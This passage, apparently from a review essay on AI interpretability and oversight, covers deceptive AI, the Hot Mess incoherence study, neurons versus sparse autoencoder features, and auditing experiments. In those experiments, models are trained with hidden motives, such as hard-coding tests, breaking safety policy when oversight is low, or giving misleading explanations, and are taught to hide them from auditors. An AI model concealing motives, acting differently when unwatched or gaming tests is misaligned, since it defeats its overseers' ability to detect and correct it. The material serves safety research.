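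Soares admits that the story is fanciful. He argues that facts about the world may make deception effective, and that a good general problem-solver will tend to discover what is effective. Each mental step in the story is harmless and useful in other contexts, so developers couldn't train it out without making the AI worse at its job. Smith and colleagues give a simpler example of a pattern of behavior with no dedicated internal component. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another, because its search keeps finding them rather than because it has an internal feature for them. They don't find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models.

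Researchers might avoid both problems by looking for a mismatch between what a model believes and what it says, rather than for deceptive intent. Such mismatches include strategic lies and many other falsehoods, and researchers can produce examples of them much more easily. Developers could question a model after each task and run the detector on its answers. Smith and colleagues think this would help, but note that researchers would still need to know what the model believes and whether fiction counts as falsehood.

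The detector would also miss deception that involves no false statement, such as waiting for a convenient weekday. Questioning the AI might still expose this. If the operators asked why it had waited, it would have to either lie, which the detector might catch, or give a true reason such as "requests go through faster on that day", which ought to make them suspicious.

Soares mainly warns about training an AI not to deceive while leaving it with aims that deception would serve. His argument gives developers more reason to want to read those aims, since one solution he allows is an AI that really wouldn't further its aims by deceiving its operators.

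### Concepts that people lack

An AI with more knowledge of a field than people have may represent concepts that nobody has named. A tool that describes its activations in English would have to use the nearest familiar term. The tool might report a goal of "customer satisfaction" when the AI's actual goal matches customer satisfaction only in the cases people have examined.

Chalmers accepts that some of an AI's attitudes may be inexpressible in any existing language, and suggests that people may need new notation for them. He also observes that a representation can have definite content without resembling a sentence. For example, we can say which arrangement of places would make a mouse's internal map accurate. Developers could perhaps describe an alien goal in a similar way, by working out which outcomes would satisfy it. For control, they mostly need to know whether those outcomes include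 people dying or losing power over the AI, which people already have the concepts to describe. Finding this out becomes much harder if only the AI can work out what its plans would lead to.

### Systems with no stable goal

There may also be no lasting goal to read. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, investigated whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being inconsistent. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

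error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias. The researchers define a model's *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, which runs from 0 to 1.

The study took at least 30 samples per question from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. More capable models have since replaced them all. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems, and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected.

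Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could partly explain this, but Hägele and colleagues also found the pattern when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the attempts were similarly accurate. On one question about disconnection, which they chose because it was among the most variable, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

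Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably. A small survey also found that people judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent. Five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

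Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure gives only weak support for this. If a model's code passes a unit test (an automatic check on the code) in 27 of 30 runs, the error is 0.1, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. The error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is therefore 0.9. For any single pass-or-fail test, the error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that deliberately sabotaged its code in three runs would therefore get the same score as one that made careless mistakes in three.

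*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure would rate a model as very incoherent if its error were tiny but mostly variance, and would rate a rock as very coherent. It also argues that the paper essentially assumes away deceptive schemers. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that the measure covers only the share of error due to variance, not the error's total size or how consistent a model is when it succeeds, and he revised Anthropic's blog post to say so. In the discussion of the critique, one of the paper's authors agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. Another response, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding about longer reasoning but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and fixes.

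The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the models' training had seriously misspecified success on them. Where training does reward the wrong thing, as Model B's would, they expect the resulting bias to account for most of the error in more capable models.

The study is still a reason not to assume that one fixed goal explains everything a model does over a long task. If the way a model ranks its options changes from run to run, developers would need to keep reading its internals while it works.

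### Weather without molecules

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, objects more generally to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network through its individual neurons and circuits. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that nobody could find by examining the parts. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following each molecule. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences affected the choice.

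The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and Hendrycks doubts that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph. If they could, the model probably wouldn't have needed to be so large. A summary would also lose the unusual cases, where many of the dangers are. He adds that promising methods have a poor record. One popular technique highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, but the highlighted parts barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. In a language model, one study found a neat pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron, but the pattern vanished with a different set of sentences.

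This is a strong case against expecting a complete explanation of a large model. But developers can make useful predictions without one, as weather forecasters do, and Hendrycks agrees. The AI Frontiers essay recommends working from the top down, by studying patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or suppressing the ones that matter for safety. A paragraph-long explanation might cover whether a model would take an opportunity to seize power, even though it couldn't cover everything the model would do.

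Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, so they know how far to trust their methods. People who predict an AI's behaviour on dangerous inputs get no such feedback, and those inputs are the kind of unusual case that a summary tends to leave out.

### What better tools could fix

Some of these limits would remain even with perfect tools. Chalmers notes that, according to the most popular philosophical theories, what a state represents depends partly on the system's surroundings, so it can't be determined from the numbers inside a network alone. Beliefs can also be vague in ways that more data wouldn't resolve. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who believes they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. A tool also can't find a stable goal in a system that doesn't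 have one, or rule out every motive that nobody has thought of.

These limits are less of a problem for control than they might seem. It may be unclear whether Model B's goal is to make the tests pass or to make the test report show no failures, but that doesn't matter while both goals would lead it to edit the same file. If B could also forge the report, the two goals might lead to different actions, and a better tool or a further experiment could then find a difference between them.

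Better tools could plausibly help with much of the rest by showing how a network combines concepts, distinguishing its goals from its beliefs, searching more of its long tail and describing some of its unfamiliar concepts. Defining deception and collecting good examples of it mostly require more careful experiments.

The lack of ground truth is the most stubborn obstacle, because a better tool needs checking as much as a worse one does.

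## Evidence from reverse-engineering: neurons, features and circuits

A researcher who claims to have found the part of a network that makes it refuse dangerous requests can test the claim without knowing in advance what the network wants. They can suppress that part and see whether the refusals stop. Attempts to take a network apart in this way usually follow four steps:

1. Choose the units to study, such as single neurons or patterns across many neurons.
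2. Label each unit by working out what makes it active and what effect it has.
3. Trace how the units influence one another and the output. Researchers call a connected set of units that does an identifiable job a circuit.
4. Intervene by suppressing, amplifying or replacing some of the units, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used these steps to explain an odd behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and Haiku got every one right. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent.

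The researchers studied features, which are patterns of activation that stand for recognisable concepts. They labelled some features as detecting harm and others as related to refusal. To trace the connections, they looked at attention, which a network uses to draw on earlier words while it processes the current one. The harm and refusal features together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. When the researchers steered against a single refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93 per cent.

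That is good evidence that the feature matters to this behaviour. A model that deliberately gave the wrong answer every time would score zero, but this one scored 48.1 per cent, about what guessing would produce. That score fits a model that has lost access to the right answer better than one that is consistently lying, although an average can't rule out a mixture of the two. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

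### More concepts than neurons

The neuron is the obvious unit to start with. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each word, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. Within a layer, attention first brings in information from other words, and then a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each word separately. Neurons are the units inside the MLP. Each neuron produces one number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream.

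Most researchers gave up on single neurons because so many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. When Anthropic (2023) explained why it was looking for other units, one of its examples was a neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the observation through a decade of experiments. In 2013, for instance, researchers studying vision models found that single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

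The leading explanation was superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the activations. Suppose a network has only two neurons and needs to represent three concepts. It can treat the two activations as coordinates on a flat sheet and point the concepts 120 degrees apart:

| Active concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
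|---|---|---|
| Software tests | 1 | 0 |
| Cats | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so it looks polysemantic even though each concept has a clear direction. However, the concepts interfere with each other. When tests and cats are both active, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and a measurement along the "tests" direction gives 0.5 instead of 1. When all three concepts are active, the activations cancel out to roughly zero, the same as when none are active. The arrangement therefore works only if few concepts are active at once. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so they can fit a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles and barely interfere.

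### Sparse autoencoders and the remainder

If networks use superposition, researchers have to find the directions before they can study anything else. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that learns a dictionary of directions. It approximates an activation vector x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a dictionary vector that stands for one feature, and b is a constant vector. Each f is the strength of a feature on this input, which can be zero or positive. The dictionary can have many more entries than x has numbers. In the standard version, training adjusts the SAE to minimise this quantity, averaged over many inputs:

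(distance between x and its approximation)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term, the reconstruction error, penalises the SAE for losing information. The second, the sparsity penalty, penalises it for using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the SAE could reproduce x using features as tangled as the original neurons. Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, described an SAE for a one-layer model in October 2023 and one for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024.

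Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it most strongly, but this can mislead them. In a more recent experiment, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when the researchers suppressed it. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features all looked as if they might mean "blue", but they differed on closer inspection. Because the researchers selected these groups, the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

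An SAE's approximation is also never exact. When it replaces the real activations at one layer, the model's predictions usually become as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power (Bushnaq, 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*). Tracing a circuit may require replacing several layers, which could do more damage. Bushnaq thought many people had missed how large the damage was because papers reported the losses on a scale that made them look small.

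A claim that an SAE has found all of a model's motives has to account for this remainder. Making the remainder smaller helps only a little, because rare features barely affect it. Suppose a feature is active on one word in a million and, when active, accounts for a tenth of the activation's squared size. Leaving it out adds only about one part in ten million to the average relative error, so training barely rewards learning it. A motive that becomes active only when a model has a real chance to seize power could easily be that rare.

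A clean-looking set of SAE features doesn't prove much by itself either. Researchers have trained SAEs on networks with random weights and found that the usual summary scores often can't show whether an SAE has captured anything the network learned.

### Planning a rhyme

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, which a list of features doesn't explain. The method produces an attribution graph, a map of the computation behind the model's response to one prompt. The researchers first train a replacement for the MLP blocks. It resembles an SAE, but it predicts the blocks' output instead of reproducing their input. They run the prompt, record which of the replacement's features are active, and calculate how much each one contributes to later features and to the next word. The graph keeps the strongest connections and includes whatever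 the replacement gets wrong as unexplained error. Because the graph describes the replacement and not the original model, the researchers have to test it by intervening in the original.

In their best-known example, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The model had evidently chosen a word in advance and composed the line to reach it, rather than improvising the line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

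The method doesn't always work this well. Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The original graphs also took the model's attention as given, so they showed what information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to it. A later extension covered attention, and Goel and colleagues built on it.

The plan to rhyme lasts only until the end of the line. A lasting goal would have to explain why the model was trying to rhyme at all, and what it would do in other tasks. For Model B, the coding model whose only aim is to make the tests pass, an attribution graph might show a feature for "edit the test file" before the model writes the command, much as the other graph showed "rabbit". But the same plan could come from a model that believed the user wanted the tests updated. To find Model B's criterion,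 researchers would need graphs from many different tasks. They would have to find a component that repeatedly pushes the choice towards passing tests, and show that changing it changes the choice in tasks they had not used to find it.

### Disappointing results on practical tasks

Also in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Ordinary probes, trained directly on the activations, were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The same was true of a probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the SAE had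 lost relevant information. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

DeepMind had labelled examples of what it was looking for, and probes work best under those conditions. SAEs are supposed to be more useful for finding things nobody has thought to look for, so researchers also test them in audits of models with planted motives. The lost information is a problem in these audits too, because an auditor can't find a motive in an SAE's output if the SAE has discarded it.

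Two months before DeepMind's results, researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups jointly set out the field's open problems. The field had no settled theory of what the right parts of a network are. SAEs divide up the activations but leave out the mechanisms in the weights that produce them. This is a particular problem when looking for a lasting goal, which is probably stored in the weights. Researchers also too readily treated plausible explanations as findings. One remedy was to test explanations against other methods on practical tasks, as DeepMind later did. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has since moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards immediate safety work.

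### The return to neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons, which the field had given up on as units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that explaining a model's behaviour takes no more MLP neurons than SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. In another task, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. The researchers found small groups of neurons that handled individual steps, and could change the answer by steering them.

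The idea reached a much wider audience in October 2026 through *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that the field misread its evidence for superposition, including evidence he had helped produce. The neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape that they share. He also retrained Inception v1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, almost none of the original's neurons were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of the new version's were.

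If superposition caused the mixing of unrelated concepts, smaller networks should mix more of them. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones did not. They had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars, while the large ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

Cammarata's main estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign separately as a "pole". He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model, even by its most generous measure.

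The new figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Cammarata counts such growth as one job with offshoots. The figure also depends on which activations are treated as too weak to count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on a single score.

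In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it active. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, responds both to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to the John who wrote one of the Gospels. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", a link between two topics that otherwise look unrelated. The automated description of the neuron's activity didn't mention this link.

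They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Facts were more spread out, so making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts. The 1 per cent figure doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90 per cent, because a neuron could do several jobs in different contexts without ever doing two at once.

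### How well the neuron results hold up

Cammarata and his colleagues followed the essay with a technical paper in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word to a few of its specialised blocks of neurons. They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen blocks, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.

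Random text is an easy comparison, though. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of every 1,000, and the predictions are wrong for 5 per cent of the passages that activate it and 5 per cent of those that don't. Only about 2 per cent of the passages the description picks out will then activate the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also ran harder tests. When they switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description, the simulation repaired 73 per cent of the damage they thought repairable where the neuron was strongly active. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

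The first detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in error and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per word. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The paper also recalculated the figure for Goodfire's model, because the original test had left out a block that processes every word. Including that block raised the share of active neurons the model kept from 7.8 to about 18 per cent.

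This weakens the claim that large networks are simple, but a network can use a great many neurons that each have a clear job. The group hasn't yet tested Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate. Like an SAE's small reconstruction error, the small average rise in error gives little information about neurons that matter only in very rare situations.

Other researchers doubt that the findings change much. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the leading models work. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, since a researcher could label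 most of the neurons in a model and still understand very little of how they work together.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but thinks that having it everywhere in the network would create too much interference. If so, Cammarata would be largely right about neurons, though probes and other tools that read the residual stream would still have to deal with overlapping concepts. However, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, 2026) still treats neurons as polysemantic and superposition as an obstacle to reading a network's weights.

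### From concepts to goals

Suppose Cammarata is right and researchers can label nearly every neuron in Model B. They would find neurons for software tests, editing files, failure and the user's request. Model A, which tries to do what the user asked, would probably have them too, because it needs the same concepts to write code. The models would differ in how these concepts combine to favour one action over another, and labels for individual neurons don't show that.

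Tracing the combinations is much more work. Suppose 2 to 4 per cent of the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one word, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 neurons, were as poorly understood as the leftover poles in Qwen3-32B. Many of them might be irrelevant to the model's motives, but a researcher would have to show that. AI agents can do much of this work, as they did for Tigges and colleagues, but the agents' explanations also need checking.

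Neurons are already of some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons usually did worse than trained classifiers, but steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had added. This comparison lets an auditor focus on what retraining changed without having to understand the whole network. The auditor would still need further experiments to tell a new goal from a new habit.

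Of all these results, the refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closest to a criterion for choosing between options, since it helped determine whether the model gave a correct answer to someone who had announced harmful intent. But Goel and colleagues showed this only for 129 two-choice questions. If the feature is part of a lasting disposition to withhold help from dangerous people, suppressing it should also change how Haiku writes code or gives advice for them. If it affects only multiple-choice answers, the mechanism is much narrower, and its label would wrongly suggest a motive.

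## Experiments on models with planted motives

If a tool indicated that Claude 3.5 Haiku had a lasting disposition to withhold help from dangerous people, nobody could tell whether that was right. Researchers avoid this problem with model organisms, which are models they have deliberately trained to have a particular motive. They give the model to auditors who don't know the motive, then compare the auditors' answers with the motive they trained in.

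A fair test also needs control models with nothing to hide, because otherwise an auditor who suspected every model would score well. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained small models in pairs. One model in each pair misbehaves only when its instructions suggest that oversight is low, for example by doing the first part of a long task and then stopping. They trained the other on the same requests but with good answers throughout, so a tool that flags both has not distinguished the misbehaving model from the control.

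Model organisms are artificial by design. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith says the plan is to isolate one component of a danger under laboratory conditions and then make the experiments more realistic, with researchers doing less and less to cause the bad behaviour. In the main experiments so far, researchers have still chosen the behaviour and trained for it directly.

### A game for human auditors

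*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to try to get high scores from the reward model, the automated grader that scores answers during training, and to conceal this goal. The goal was similar to that of Model B, the coding model whose only goal is to pass its tests. Four teams then investigated the trained model without knowing what its goal was, and three of them found it.

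SAEs were among the techniques available, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the successes to inspecting the active features. But Marks and colleagues also used methods that need no access to the internals. One was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, since a model that has learned to conceal something as the assistant may reveal it when writing in another role.

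The game showed that auditors can sometimes find a concealed goal, but not how often. Three of the four teams succeeded, and even if the teams had been interchangeable, that result would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. In another game, which Sheshadri and colleagues also mention, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

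Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and used an AI agent as the auditor. They made each one by training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours.

Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others need a particular setting. One version of PRISM-4 leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. The version closest to Model B hard-codes the test cases of impossible programming problems and presents the result as a complete solution.

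The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented reports of evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, so the model learned it from descriptions of itself.

After this training, many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made them poor stand-ins for a system that hides its motives. So the researchers trained them not to confess. An automated attacker extracted confessions, and another language model rewrote the replies to remove the admissions. In the milder of two methods, the models being trained learned from the rewritten replies. In the tougher one, called KTO, they also learned from the original confessions, as examples of what not to say. Each behaviour therefore came in four versions,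 one for each combination of planting method and confession training.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target, set the target's instructions and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or word fragments), it had to name ten candidate behaviours, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. Each tool got 896 runs, 16 on each model.

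| What the investigator had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled replies, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques, without the generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
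| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In raw text completion, the model continues a document without the usual chat formatting. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply for it. These techniques didn't help when Haiku had to write its own prompts, but they helped a lot once a second model generated a varied batch of prompts and ran them all.

These techniques may work largely by recovering the training data. Text completion succeeded in over 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents, whichever way the researchers had trained them not to confess. On models trained on transcripts, the gains were modest, and with KTO they mostly vanished. When the model that was lenient toward Anthropic researchers was made to write user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and Haiku then followed up on the clue. If a motive arose by accident in ordinary training,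 the model would have no documents about it to recite, so the 58 per cent probably overstates how well the techniques would work on real systems.

The white-box tools did worse. Averaged over all five, they raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had only the milder training against confession. On transcript-trained models with the same milder training, success stayed at about 34 per cent. On KTO models, adding a white-box tool lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. Neither SAEs nor the logit lens, which reads an intermediate activation as if it were the model's final output, helped much on any type of model. The strongest white-box tools were activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, and steering with a vector derived from confessions.

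The strength of an all-clear as evidence depends heavily on which of these models a real system resembles. Suppose a developer starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a model has no hidden fault, and the investigator never raises a false alarm. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the investigator found the behaviour in 86.6 per cent of runs using text completion, so an all-clear would raise the odds to about 67 to 1. On transcript-trained models with KTO, the success rate averaged 22.2 per cent across tools, so an all-clear would raise the odds only to about 12 to 1.

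Even those figures overstate the investigator's performance, because it also raises false alarms, and a successful run can contain nine wrong guesses. Some of the guesses that seem wrong may be correct, since Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the faults that Llama already had, and Haiku may have been reporting those.

### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

Several tools turned up good evidence that never became a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

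In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, Haiku never called it. When Haiku could prefill the model's replies, it often used an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

The tools sometimes misled Haiku. With chat alone, it identified the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. With Petri's transcripts, it succeeded in only 37, because it asked the model far fewer questions and spent many of them on Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation. The transcripts did help with a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, raising the number of successful runs from 17 to 41. Honesty steering did the most harm, because it often made models claim faults they didn't have, which Haiku then investigated.

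The most instructive failure was on the hard-coding model. The SAE showed features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to hard-coding tests. Haiku asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but it had no hypothesis about what the model did with such problems and never checked whether the model was hard-coding tests.

The same kind of evidence was enough in another case, where a model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. With chat alone, Haiku spotted this in 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model. SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government raised that to 8, because Haiku could use them to work out which subject to ask about. But text completion raised it to 15, so the SAE helped but wasn't necessary.

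Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 is far behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger investigator would probably learn more from the same evidence, but it could not make up for a tool that found none.

### When a model explains itself

If Haiku could have found the regulation bias by prompting, the SAE's success is only weak evidence for the value of looking inside. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. Researchers may credit a white-box tool with a discovery that a few well-chosen questions would have produced, in which case the tool's score doesn't show how well it would work on a model that gives false answers. To avoid this, they controlled the statements each model makes about itself.

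The experiment used 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, trained to answer yes or no to cases described by ten labelled facts. The question might be whether to buy a certain car, choose a certain film or break a safety policy. Each model follows its own randomly generated decision tree, which uses one to four of the facts. These rules are closer to motivations than most AuditBench behaviours are, because each is a criterion for choosing between two options.

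In a simplified version of one of their examples, the model breaks the safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. It then gets a case with low oversight, no logging and a risk of 90, so the rule gives "yes". The user in this case is also unauthorised and has a trust score of 22 out of 100, and the request has a complexity of 85.

A third of the models learned to explain their answers truthfully. In this case, such a model would cite the oversight, the logging and the risk. Another third learned to give false explanations, based on facts that play no part in the rule. One of these models might cite the unauthorised user, the low trust score and the complex request, all of which are true and sound relevant. If somebody switches logging on, the model's answer changes to "no", although none of the facts it cited have changed. The remaining models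 were not trained to explain their answers.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can add:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

D is the set of cases whose answers the auditor has already seen, V is the model's explanation, and W is the tool's output. X is a new case and Y is the model's answer to it. Acc* is the best possible accuracy in predicting Y from X and the information in the brackets. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has everything else. It is measured in nats, so learning the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds reduces uncertainty by ln 2, or about 0.69.

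Suppose an auditor has seen ten cases and has two equally likely rules left. Both require low oversight and no logging, but one adds "risk above 70" and the other "trust below 50". The two rules disagree on one new case in five. The auditor will be right on half of those cases and all the others, or 90 per cent overall. A tool that reveals which fact the model uses would raise this to 100 per cent, a gain of 10 points. The tool provides 0.69 nats of information on a fifth of cases and none on the rest, so I is about 0.14 and the formula's upper limit on the gain is 26 points, well above the actual 10.

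The formula is most useful when I is zero, as it is when the model has truthfully stated its whole rule. The auditor can then work out every answer, so no tool can add anything. Testing interpretability on honest models therefore can't show whether it would help with dishonest ones. The zero on the left of the formula means that extra information never hurts an ideal auditor, but honesty steering showed that real auditors aren't ideal.

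In the experiment, GPT-5.1 received ten cases with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool, and wrote a guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then used that guess to predict the model's answers in 90 new cases. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions.

| Added to the ten cases | No explanation training | Truthful models | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
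| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model was the best method when its explanation was true and the worst when it was false. When the explanation was missing or false, gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points. A gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would shift if one of the facts changed slightly, and relevance patching is a refined version of this. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing did not reliably improve the results.

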